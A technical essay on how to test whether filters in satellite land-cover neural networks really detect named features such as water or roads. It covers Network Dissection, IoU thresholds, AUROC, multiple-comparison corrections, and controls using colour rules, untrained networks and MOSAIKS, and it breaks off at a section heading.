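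The top 25 images are only 0.3% of a collection of 8,000. They show what the filter responds to most strongly, but not how it responds to the other 99.7%. They also show more than one feature that the filter could be named after. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel point out that the top photographs for a filter sensitive to feathers would probably show birds, and therefore beaks, claws and sky as well. Similarly, satellite images that show roads often show buildings too.

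In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people can learn about a filter from example images. They used a network trained on everyday photographs and showed participants nine images that strongly activated a filter and nine that activated it least. Participants then picked which of two new photographs they thought would activate the filter strongly. In the first experiment, with ten participants, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With synthetic images generated to activate the filter as much as possible, they were right 82% of the time.

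In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 73% of the time when guided by a single strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when guided by nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Experts on these networks did no better than lay people. The 2016 article in *Science* showed one image per filter, which is close to the condition in which participants did worst.

These encouraging scores came from a task that was easy by design. One of the two new photographs came from the very top of the filter's activation range and the other from the very bottom, and Borowski and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for less extreme images. Matching pictures is also easier than naming what they share. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

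People do much worse when they have to say which part of a picture matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) started with photographs that strongly activated a filter and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a grey or coloured square, placed where it reduced the filter's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the filter more. Without example images, they were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could often guess that covering the main object would reduce the response more. Showing them the photographs that most activated the filter raised this only to 66 or 67%.

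In one version of that experiment, the researchers blurred each example image except for the patch that mattered most to the filter, which resembles laying an activation map over a photograph. This pointed participants to the right feature, but their accuracy stayed in the same range. Knowing where a filter responds in some images therefore did not help people much to predict what it would respond to in the next one, and naming a filter requires that prediction.

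The 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then tested less extreme images. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen filters, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. When the two new photographs were the most and least activating available, participants scored about 80% across the networks. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the filter's responses. Accuracy had already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile. The filters that participants predicted best in the easy test did not reliably stay predictable in the harder ones.

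In a collection of 8,000 images, the 99th percentile is the image ranked 80th. So if satellite filters behave like these, a name based on the top 25 could stop predicting the response before the hundredth image. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of responses and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. This makes it less likely that a filter responds to different things at different strengths, making the top images unrepresentative of the rest, but it doesn't rule out a gradual change in what the filter responds to.

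Newer and more capable networks are still hard to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested six vision transformers, image networks that rely on comparing patches rather than on sliding filters. The study used sparse autoencoders to separate each network's internal values into features, then tested whether people could predict where a feature would respond in a new image and whether they could accurately describe what it represents. In 13,400 responses from 377 participants, four large general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were consistently harder to interpret than conventionally trained networks of the same size. A network's task performance was unrelated to how easily people could interpret it, so an accurate land-cover model may be just as hard to interpret as a poor one.

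All of these experiments used ordinary photographs. Satellite images may be easier, since a few kinds of land cover fill most of them, or harder, since few people are used to looking at the ground from above.

### The same filter in another collection

The name a researcher gives a filter can also change with the set of images used. The clearest evidence comes from text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined BERT, a language model, by finding the sentences in a large set that most activated a single neuron, the counterpart of a filter. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one collection strongly suggested song titles. In another collection, made up of 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many neurons seemed to have a clear and consistent meaning within each collection, so a researcher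 with only one collection would have had no reason to doubt that meaning.

*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that covers the same work, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have shown only one. The survey attributes this partly to how sentences from the same collection cluster together in BERT's internal values, so clearly that a simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. Each collection therefore covers a different part of what a neuron can respond to, and the strongest examples in one collection may not resemble those in another.

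Satellite image collections differ in similar ways, by climate, season and sensor. The imaginary filter for long pale lines would be an example of the same illusion, since it could be mistaken for a road filter or a riverbed filter. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends using several datasets. For a satellite network, that could mean ranking the images again in a dry region and a wet one, or in a second season, and keeping the filter's name only if it fits each time.

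### A fairer display

The simplest improvement is to print images from the whole range of responses. With 8,000 images, a figure could show five drawn at random from the top 25, five each from around ranks 80, 400, 1,200 and 4,000, and five from the bottom. Ranks 80, 400 and 1,200 match the percentiles in the harder tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. Thirty images take little more room than the 25 per filter in the Stanford appendix. All thirty should share one brightness scale, with the cells left unsmoothed.

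Readers could then see how far down the ranking the name still fits. Suppose a quarter of all the images contain a prominent road. If all five top images show roads but only about a quarter of those near rank 400 do, the name "road" describes little beyond the filter's strongest responses. Five images are too few to estimate the share that show roads, but a count over 100 images at each level would estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

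The choice of filters needs the same care. If people could name only 26 of the 256 filters in a layer, a researcher who looked through them all could still fill a figure with four excellent examples. The probability that four filters drawn at random would all have names is

$$\frac{26\cdot 25\cdot 24\cdot 23}{256\cdot 255\cdot 254\cdot 253}\approx \frac{1}{11{,}700}$$

If four randomly selected filters all had clear names, that would be strong evidence that many filters do. Four hand-picked filters are much weaker evidence, because they could be found whether few or many filters have clear names. A fair figure would show a few random filters from the same layer beside the chosen ones and treat both groups the same way.

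Hand-picking filters may do less harm than this suggests. Borowski and colleagues compared filters selected for being easy to interpret with random ones, and participants did only slightly better on the selected filters, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. However, they used the easy matching test, in which people often succeeded without being able to explain why, so the result does not show that random filters are as easy to name.

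The most direct check is to have people use the names to make predictions. Someone who did not choose the names could look at pairs of new images, drawn from the middle of the activation range as well as the ends, and say which will activate the "water" filter more. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had 30 people judge each filter. At that rate, a figure with four filters would need 120 answers for each level of difficulty.

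## Scoring a filter against a land-cover map

Asking people to predict a filter's responses is slow. With a reference map, a computer can instead count how often the filter's high responses fall on water across thousands of images. Researchers developed this scoring method on everyday photographs, and some of its settings give misleading results for land cover.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to name filters without relying on anyone's eye. They assembled Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 classes, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. They then scored each filter as if it were a crude program for outlining one of these classes:

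1. Run every photograph through the network and collect the filter's activation maps.
2. Find the filter's threshold, the value that only 0.5% of its responses exceed across all positions in all photographs.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph, placing each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field and interpolating between the centres.
4. Mark every pixel at or above the threshold. These pixels form the filter's mask.
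5. Compute the IoU between the mask and the labelled pixels of each class.
6. Name the filter after the class with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

With *M* for the mask of filter *k* on image *x*, and *L* for the pixels labelled as class *c*, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all the images before the division, so one large lake counts for more than many ponds. Each filter has its own threshold because filters' responses can differ in scale. The third step avoids the shift that simple stretching causes near the edges of an image.

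In AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, the first two layers detected mostly colours and textures, while the fifth detected more objects and parts. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether a filter's name described most of 15 highlighted image patches. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by other people for the fifth layer, compared with 37% and 82% for the first. These percentages cover only the filters that people could name, which included 194 of the 256 in the fifth layer.

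In their most informative experiment, Bau and colleagues mixed the filters of AlexNet's fifth layer. At each position, this layer produces 256 numbers, one per filter, which define a point in a space with 256 axes. The researchers rotated these axes at random, so that each new axis was a weighted blend of all the old filters. A rotation loses no information, since later layers could undo it. The blends matched 80% fewer classes than the original filters, whereas they would have matched about as many if recognisable classes lay in every direction.

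Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give a longer account of the work in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of matches fell in both. When they retrained AlexNet's last layers on rotated values, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation. The matches therefore depend on the individual filters, but a network can be about as accurate without filters that match.

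Researchers have since changed almost every part of the method. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) raised the share of marked pixels to 1% and used another network's outlines instead of human ones. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) adapted the method to chest X-rays, where some labels were only boxes around the diseased area. Newer methods use vision-language models to write the descriptions. However, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) points out that such a model is itself opaque, and that most agricultural image collections have no pixel labels to check it against.

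Land-cover maps can supply those labels for satellite and aerial images. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) studied two land-cover networks using aerial photographs and masks from the Cropland Data Layer, a map of US crops. *NeurEO* (van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis, 2026) applied related ideas to AlphaEarth, a model that condenses satellite data into 64 numbers for each place.

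### Fitting the threshold to the class

In a hypothetical satellite scene of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 200,000 pixels are water. The top 0.5% of a filter's responses gives a mask of 5,000 pixels. If all of them lie on water, the intersection is 5,000 pixels and the union is 200,000, so the IoU is 0.025. The filter scores below the 0.04 cut-off even though its mask contains no mistakes.

If the same mask lay wholly on roads, the IoU would be 5,000/20,000, or 0.25, six times the cut-off. This is ten times the score for water only because the scene has a tenth as much road as water.

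Suppose the researcher marks the top 20% of responses instead. The mask has 200,000 pixels, of which 140,000 lie on water. The IoU is 140,000/260,000, or 0.54. Although 30% of this mask's pixels are not on water, its IoU is more than 20 times that of the small mask, whose pixels all lie on water.

Two simple formulas help to interpret such scores. If the mask covers a share *m* of all pixels and the class covers a share *c*, the highest possible IoU, and the IoU to expect from a mask placed at random, are

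$$\text{IoU}_{\max}=\frac{\min(m,c)}{\max(m,c)}\qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}=\frac{mc}{m+c-mc}$$

| Mask | Class | IoU | Random mask | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pixels, all on water | Water | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 pixels, all on roads | Roads | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 200,000 pixels, 70% on water | Water | 0.54 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

With a 0.5% mask, no class that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can reach the 0.04 cut-off. This mattered little for Broden's 584 object classes, since at most seven of them could be that common without overlapping. A land-cover map may have only ten classes, and forest or cropland can easily cover more than an eighth of a region. With a 20% mask the cut-off is too low, because a random mask would score 0.11 on water and pass.

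A better rule is to mark as many pixels as the class covers, so 20% for water and 2% for roads. Researchers should also report the random and highest possible scores beside the IoU. They should choose the mask sizes before they see any scores, because trying many thresholds and keeping the best one would inflate every filter's score.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

Precision is the share of the mask that lies on the class, and recall is the share of the class that the mask covers. The small mask on water has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.025, and these two numbers describe it much better than its IoU does. But a high value for only one of them can lead to a poor label for the filter. A filter for rivers has perfect precision for "river", but also for "water" and for "anything that is not a building". A filter that responds to all vegetation has perfect recall for "maize".

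Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness. They took good names for filters and similar units, then either deleted half of the labels at random or added as many false labels as there were true ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. IoU passed, as did correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision, recall and AUROC each failed one of the tests. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round from most authors, because they treat the name as the prediction and the filter's response as the truth.)

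AUROC has real advantages for land cover. It needs no threshold, and guessing gives 0.5 however common the class is. Its weakness is a bias towards narrow names. After Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of the labels, the AUROC fell noticeably for only about 53% of the units. Suppose a filter responds strongly to all the water in the scene, and equally to every kind of water, but a researcher scores it against "reservoir", which covers 10,000 pixels. A reservoir pixel beats all 800,000 land pixels and, on average, half of the 190,000 other water pixels, so

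$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{800{,}000+95{,}000}{990{,}000}\approx 0.90$$

If the mask covers all the water, only 5% of the mask lies on reservoirs and the IoU is 0.05, so that result supports the name "reservoir" less strongly than it appears to.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues encountered this bias when they named units by AUROC in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023). The highest scores usually went to a single narrow class, so they added an option to exclude classes below a minimum size. AUROC is also less certain for rare classes. In simulations from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), AUROC and recall had much larger errors than IoU and precision when a class made up 0.1% of the samples.

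A study of a water filter could therefore report IoU, precision and recall at a stated mask size, and AUROC for the full range of responses. Correlation is worth adding because it separated right names from wrong ones better than any other score in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues on units whose correct names were known.

### When the reference map is wrong

In all these scores, any disagreement with the map counts as a filter error. Suppose an image has 200,000 water pixels, and the map misses 20,000 of them and labels 20,000 land pixels as water. Even a filter that marks the real water perfectly would have an IoU of only 180,000/220,000, or 0.82. It helps to know the map's error rate before deciding that 0.6 is a poor score.

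Map errors can also raise a filter's score, because many land-cover maps are made by models that can confuse the same things as the filter. If both the map and the filter mistake mountain shadows for water, each shared mistake counts as a success, and the darkness filter from the shoreline example scores higher than it should. Testing the filter on a small set of points that people have checked on the ground or in sharper images would reveal these shared mistakes.

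A filter's score can also suffer when the map and the image come from different dates. A reservoir might cover 10,000 pixels in a map made after the rains and 6,000 in an image from the dry season. A perfect filter would then score 0.6 on that reservoir. Clouds hide the ground, so *DeepGlobe 2018* (2018), a mapping competition, left pixels labelled "unknown" out of its land-cover scores. Researchers scoring a filter can do the same, provided they also remove those pixels before setting its threshold.

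Misalignment lowers IoU most for narrow features. If the map is one pixel out of place, a perfect mask of a lake 100 pixels square still has an IoU of 0.98. For a road two pixels wide, a sideways shift of one pixel reduces the IoU to 0.33, and for a road one pixel wide it reduces it to zero. A low score for roads may therefore be due more to errors in the map than to the filter.

Coarse pixels have much the same effect. On a map with 30-metre pixels, a river ten metres wide either disappears or becomes three times too wide, which limits a perfect filter to an IoU of about 0.33. The filter's activation map can also be coarser than the land-cover map. In the Stanford network, fifth-layer cells are 38 metres apart, so an unsmoothed chain of cells along an eight-metre road would score about 0.2 at best. Correlating the filter's responses with the share of each cell that is road is fairer, because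 it removes the penalty for coarse cells.

### The best of 5,120 scores

A layer with 256 filters and a map with 20 classes give 5,120 filter-class pairs to compare. If each filter is named after its highest-scoring class, some of those names will be due to chance. Even if no filter was related to land cover, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 256 significant matches, an average of one per filter.

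Testing many comparisons without correcting for their number can produce false matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how, in 2009, brain researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without this correction found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The simplest correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.001%.

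Satellite pixels make the correction harder, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. A lake of 10,000 pixels is closer to one piece of evidence than to 10,000. Bykov and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test to check whether an AUROC could be due to chance. For a filter unrelated to the class, with *n*₁ independent samples inside the class and *n*₀ outside it, the standard error of the AUROC is

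$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

Suppose the 20 classes are equally common. Treating all one million pixels as independent gives a standard error of 0.0013, so any AUROC above about 0.506 is significant after correcting for 5,120 comparisons. But if the ground varies only in blocks 50 pixels wide, the scene has 400 independent patches, 20 per class. The standard error is then 0.066, and the AUROC has to exceed about 0.79 to be significant.

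Chance alone can produce a score close to that. With 400 patches, and assuming the comparisons are independent, an unrelated filter's best AUROC among 20 classes would average about 0.62. The best of all 5,120 comparisons would be around 0.74, which would look like solid evidence beside a few well-chosen activation maps.

*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a method that also scores logical combinations of classes, which makes the search larger still. Adding only the pairs of the form "water or forest" to the 20 single classes would give 210 possible names per filter, or 53,760 comparisons in total.

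Yan and colleagues suggest testing how stable a filter's name is by drawing new collections of images at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and naming the filter again each time. If the filter is named "water" in 98 of 100 collections, the name is at least stable. For satellite images, the draws should use whole scenes or large blocks, because drawing single pixels would break up patches of similar pixels, which provide less evidence than their pixel count suggests. Even a name that stays the same in every draw can be wrong outside the region where the images were taken.

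### Naming in one region and scoring in another

The best way to avoid lucky matches is to choose a filter's name using one set of data and score it on another, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. Setting aside random pixels from satellite images is not enough, because each would lie next to pixels used for naming. In the Stanford network, the receptive fields of neighbouring fifth-layer cells overlap by about 90% along the direction between them. The two sets of images should come from separate regions, or at least from blocks much further apart than the width of a receptive field.

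A researcher could name the filters on images of Uganda, record each name and threshold, and then score only those pairs on images of Malawi. Each filter would then have one comparison instead of 20. A match that reached 0.74 by luck should fall to around 0.5, while a filter that responds to water should stay well above that. The researcher should report every filter named in Uganda, including those that failed in Malawi, because reporting only the best matches would reintroduce some of the selection bias.

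Images from a second season would show whether a "farmland" filter responds only to green crops and stops responding after the harvest. Images from another sensor would show whether the name holds only for one satellite's colours or pixel size. These images need the same bands as the network's input, and the old threshold may not suit them, so AUROC, which needs no threshold, is useful here. A filter that fails one of these tests may still fit a narrower name, such as "green fields".

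Fresh-image tests on photographs have had mixed results. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) collected new pictures from Google Images for each proposed name, used some to confirm the name, and kept the rest for a statistical test. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) ran a similar test on 64 neurons and confirmed a name if at least 80% of the pictures of the named thing activated the neuron. Names were confirmed for 32 neurons, 29 of which also responded significantly more strongly to the named thing than to other pictures.

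One confirmed neuron in that study was labeled "field". Pictures of fields activated it 94% of the time, but other pictures did so 75% of the time. The 80% rule measures only recall, so a neuron that responded to everything would pass it.

### Freiesleben's objections

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls Network Dissection impressive in its story but not in its details. He notes that even the best examples in the 2017 study have an IoU of at most 30%, and that Bau and colleagues give no reason for the 0.04 cut-off. An overlap of 4% does seem a weak basis for saying a filter represents airplanes.

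A low IoU can result from the small mask, as with the flawless water mask that scored 0.025. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, one filter in a network trained to recognise scenes had an IoU of only 9% for airplanes. But when they used its strongest response to sort images from a different collection, it separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Its IoU therefore understates how much information the filter carries about airplanes.

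However, that result is less impressive for rare things. Only two of the 1,000 classes in the new collection were airplanes. If the classes were the same size and the filter made errors equally often on images with and without airplanes, only about one in 85 of the images it flagged would show an airplane, too few to call it an airplane detector. The same arithmetic applies to a filter for reservoirs or airstrips, which cover very little of most regions.

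Bau and colleagues reported that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That is a fair defence of the cut-off for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it does not justify using 0.04 to decide whether a single filter is a detector. The rotation experiment is stronger evidence against the suspicion that such a low cut-off accepts any filter, because the rotated filters were held to the same cut-off and matched far fewer classes.

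Freiesleben also objects that few filters match any class, that only about a quarter of the classes match any filter, and that in one network up to 37 filters match "airplane". Some filters may go unmatched because Broden has no class for what they detect, and such filters cannot get the right name. A land-cover map similarly has no class for "unlit land", which may be the best description of the mixed filter that Xie and colleagues found. The 37 airplane filters count against the idea that each concept has its own filter, but they do not show that any of these filters has the wrong name. A satellite network might well have several road filters, each for a different range of angles.

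His last objection is that a filter's overlap with a labelled region does not show how the filter affects the prediction. He is right, and Bau and colleagues had to switch filters off in their 2020 study to find out. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* that methods which match a network's internal values to human labels may pick out patterns the network makes little use of.

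## Ruling out colour, texture and chance

A water filter can match a reliable land-cover map in a new region and still respond only to dark pixels. Similarly, a vegetation filter may respond only to the green of healthy plants, and a town filter only to the many edges in built-up areas. These filters do match the map, but a one-line formula might match the map just as well.

Maggiori, Charpiat and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks to Correct Satellite Image Classification Maps*, show such a filter. Their first network mapped buildings and roads in the Forez area of France, but its outlines were blurred, so they trained a second network to sharpen them, using the colour image as a guide. This second network has 32 filters, each five pixels square, that work directly on the red, green and blue bands at a resolution of about one metre. They plotted the responses of two filters.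 One detects edges in a single direction, and the other "highlights green vegetation".

At each position, the second filter computes one weighted sum of 75 numbers, from 25 pixels in three bands. A filter with a weight of +2 on green and −1 on both red and blue would also highlight vegetation, but it would highlight a green tennis court as well. The network's only classes were building, road and background, so the training labels didn't identify plants. Green ground is seldom a roof or a road, and that alone could lead training to produce a filter that marks it. Maggiori and colleagues describe their picture accurately, but it doesn't show that the network has learned what vegetation is.

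### A colour rule on the same pixels

The easiest control to run uses no neural network. For a water filter, the researcher computes NDWI and darkness (the negative of the band average), then scores both against the reference map just as for the filter, with the same pixels and mask size. For a town filter, the researcher can use the average difference between neighbouring pixels as a simple measure of edges.

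The colour rule should get the same advantages as the filter. A late-layer filter responds to a wide patch of ground, which smooths out odd pixels, so the researcher should also average NDWI over patches of several widths and pick the width that works best in the region used for naming. If the network received only red, green and blue, NDWI uses near-infrared information that the network never had, so NDWI outperforming the filter is little evidence of how simple the filter is. A fairer comparison in that case is the best weighted sum of the three visible bands, fitted in the naming region.

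A filter with the same AUROC as NDWI may be computing something very similar, or it may get the same score using different information. The researcher can check by sorting the pixels into narrow bins of nearly equal NDWI and computing the filter's AUROC within each bin. If the filter only reproduces NDWI, its AUROC will be close to 0.5 in each bin. If it still separates water from land within the bins, it must be using something else, which could be texture, shape or another combination of bands.

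A classifier that uses colour can map land cover about as well as one that uses learned features. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) classified about 1,000 square kilometres as bare soil, seasonal crops, trees, or trees mixed with crops. The same classifier reached an overall accuracy of 0.86 with either spectral indices or the raw reflectance of each band, and 0.85 with AlphaEarth's 64-number embeddings. On that task, at least, an accurate land-cover map is not evidence that a model has learned anything more than colour.

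### The same network without training

An untrained network has the same layers as the trained one but random weights, and its filter activations can still correlate with land cover. Many networks receive bands with the mean subtracted, so dark pixels have negative values. In about half of random first-layer filters, the weights add up to a negative number. If the bias is near zero, these filters respond positively to any surface that is equally dark in every band, so they act as crude darkness detectors.

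The researcher runs the control by drawing new weights from the distribution used to initialise the trained network, then repeating the whole naming procedure. If the trained water filter was the best of 256, the researcher should compare it with the best of 256 untrained filters, chosen in the same naming region and scored in the same test region. If it were compared with a single random filter, the difference in scores would reflect the search as well as the training. Repeating the control with about twenty random networks would show how much the result varies. If the best untrained filters match the trained one, training does not explain its score. If the trained filter scores much higher, training has improved it, though perhaps only by finding a better colour rule. Researchers use similar randomisation tests on class heat maps and sparse autoencoders.

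Corley, Dodhia and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting pre-trained remote sensing model benchmarks*, measured how well untrained features perform when a model uses them all together. One test used EuroSAT, which has 27,000 Sentinel-2 images in ten land-cover categories. They described each image by a list of numbers and assigned it the most common category among the five training images with the most similar lists. The simplest list held only the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each band, which stay the same however the pixels are rearranged.

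| Features | Accuracy, red, green and blue | Accuracy, all 13 bands |
|---|---|---|
| Four statistics per band | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| One layer of random filters | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| One layer of filters copied from image patches | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 73.8% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained on satellite images | 95.8% | 93.7% |

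(The ResNet-50 figures are for images enlarged to 224 pixels, and the others for the original 64.)

With three bands, training on satellite images raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 22 percentage points. With all 13 bands, the gain was 6.5 points, and 52 simple statistics did about as well as the network trained on photographs. A filter in a network with many bands can therefore more easily succeed on colour alone. On SAT-6, a set of aerial images in six categories, the same kind of statistics scored 99.6%, so a high score there would be almost no evidence that a network had learned shape or texture.

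Harder tests separate the methods better. On the random split of a third collection, So2Sat, the colour statistics reached 83.8% with three bands and the ImageNet network reached 93.0%. On the much harder Culture-10 split, they fell to 38.4% and 54.5%, so the gap grew from 9 points to 16. All of these figures come from classifying whole images using many numbers together, so they show how well colour statistics can classify images but not how any one filter works.

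### MOSAIKS: prediction with untrained filters

The most striking results with untrained filters come from a system called MOSAIKS, short for Multi-task Observation using Satellite Imagery and Kitchen Sinks. ("Random kitchen sinks" is an existing machine-learning method that passes data through many random functions and trains only a linear model on the results.) Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2021), in *A generalizable and accessible approach to machine learning with global satellite imagery*, wanted to spare researchers the cost of training a new network for every question. They took 100,000 images from across the continental United States, each about a kilometre wide and 256 pixels across. The supplement to Rolf, Proctor and colleagues' 2020 preprint of the study gives the procedure:

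1. Cut 4,096 patches, each three pixels square, from random places in the training images. Add the negative of each patch, which makes 8,192 filters.
2. "Whiten" the patches and the images. This mathematical step removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels and between bands, so that overall brightness does not dominate every response.
3. Slide each patch across each image as a filter, add a bias of 1 and apply the ReLU.
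4. Average each of the resulting activation maps into one number.
5. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the outcome of interest from the 8,192 averages.

For patch *P* number *k* and image *I*, the average is

$$x_k(I)=\frac{1}{254^2}\sum_{i=1}^{254}\sum_{j=1}^{254}\max\big(0,\;\langle P_k, I_{i,j}\rangle+1\big)$$

Here *I* with subscripts *i*, *j* is the three-by-three piece of the image at that position, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching values and adding the products. This is the quantity Xie and colleagues used to rank their images, apart from the bias and the whitening. Each filter covers a square of ground about 12 metres wide and fits into 254 positions across the image. Only the last step uses labels, so labels for forests, roads or incomes don't change the filters.

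On images left out of the fitting, MOSAIKS explained 91% of the variation in forest cover, 85% in night lights, 72% in population density, 68% in elevation, 53% in road length, 52% in house prices and 45% in income. Rolf and colleagues then trained a separate ResNet-18 for each outcome on the same images. On average, ResNet-18 explained only four percentage points more than MOSAIKS. The largest gain was 12 points, for elevation, while for house prices it explained three points less.

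They also compared MOSAIKS with the Stanford method of training a network on ImageNet and then on night lights. On 11 measures of health and living standards, MOSAIKS matched that method in Rwanda and Haiti, but in Nepal it explained eight percentage points less of the variation on average. Features from a ResNet-152 trained only on photographs did far worse than MOSAIKS on all seven American outcomes. The ResNet comparison needs some caution because Corley and colleagues later found that such features depend heavily on how researchers resize and normalise the images.

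Rolf and colleagues tried patch widths from one to 24 pixels, and three worked best for every outcome, which suggests that much of the useful information in images of this resolution lies in very local colour and texture. The trained ResNet may rely on much the same information, since its errors correlated strongly with those of MOSAIKS. The correlation is also consistent with the researchers' own explanation, that both methods had reached the limit of what satellite images can reveal about these outcomes.

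Untrained filters can also produce convincing maps. The researchers multiplied each activation map by its regression weight for forest cover, added the maps together and smoothed the result. Although the model was fitted to only one forest-cover figure per image, the combined map explained 54% of the variation in forest cover between the quarters of an image, and 32% when they divided the image into 1,024 parts. Maps from single filters may look convincing too. *Understanding features*, a chapter of the MOSAIKS manual, illustrates the method with a cartoon in which a patch cut from a river "lights up" the river, and patches from a forest and a road do the same for forest and roads. The cartoon is not an experiment, but such maps in a published figure would look just like evidence of learned filters.

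MOSAIKS predicts forest cover very well with untrained filters. This weakens a common argument about activation maps, in which a study shows a filter that follows trees and cites its network's accurate forest-cover predictions as evidence that training built a forest filter. A steady contribution to the prediction does not show that a filter learned its role either. In Rolf and colleagues' preprint, the regression's forest-cover weights for the untrained filters were similar across training samples and nearly unrelated to its elevation weights.

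MOSAIKS gets its accuracy by combining thousands of untrained filters in a regression that learns from labels, so it does not show that trained filters are meaningless or that a typical untrained filter traces a land-cover class. Its filters are also pieces of real satellite images, so a patch from a river has the river's colours. In the EuroSAT test, however, filters with purely random weights came within four percentage points of copied patches.

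Trained models have since moved further ahead on some tasks. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEarth with MOSAIKS and several other methods. For emissivity, how efficiently the ground radiates heat, AlphaEarth explained 72% of the variation and MOSAIKS 69%. In detecting land-cover change, AlphaEarth had a balanced accuracy of 78.4% and MOSAIKS, the next best, 72.0%. The gap was much wider for the water that land loses to the air, where AlphaEarth explained 58% of the variation and no other method explained more than 20%. Random filters remain useful where computing power is scarce, and *Mapping on a Budget* (2025) used them for all its experiments on where to collect training data.

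### Before retraining, and with another seed

Many satellite networks start from weights trained on photographs, so a filter may already have responded to a land-cover type before it was trained on satellite images. Retraining adjusts each filter from its earlier weights, so filter 57 in the original network corresponds to filter 57 in the retrained one. The researcher can run both versions on the same images and score them on the same pixels. If the AUROC for water is 0.90 before retraining and 0.91 after, the filter may be a water detector, but the satellite training did not make it one. A rise from 0.60 to 0.91 would be good evidence that it did. Xie and colleagues' poverty model did better with features from the retrained network than with ImageNet features, but that result does not show what retraining changed in any one filter.

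Both versions need correctly sized and normalised images. Corley and colleagues raised the EuroSAT accuracy of an ImageNet network from 82% to 91% just by enlarging the images from 64 to 224 pixels. With enlarged images but the wrong normalisation, the same network reached only 66%. Badly prepared images could therefore lower the score before retraining and make retraining look far more important than it was. Enlargement also reduces how much ground a filter covers. The 18-pixel receptive field in the earlier example would cover about 51 metres instead of 180, so the two versions should receive images of the same size.

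Retraining with a different random seed shows whether the method produces the filter repeatedly or whether it appeared in only one network. In Saitama, Du and colleagues found that their model's performance was sensitive to its starting weights. *Sight-seeing in the eyes of deep neural networks* (2018), a two-page pilot study, trained networks to tell images of Pittsburgh from images of Tokyo and found that changing the architecture changed the visualised filters.

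Filter numbers don't correspond across independently trained networks, because the order of the filters is arbitrary. The researcher has to repeat the search in each network, or look for the filter whose activation maps correlate best with the original's. A water filter found in only one of five networks supports a claim about that network, but finding one in all five supports a claim about what this kind of training tends to produce. If all five started from the same ImageNet weights, though, they may have inherited the same filter, so a fair test would need different starting weights. Even five independent successes do not rule out a colour rule, since darkness is easy for every network to detect.

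### Images that break the link

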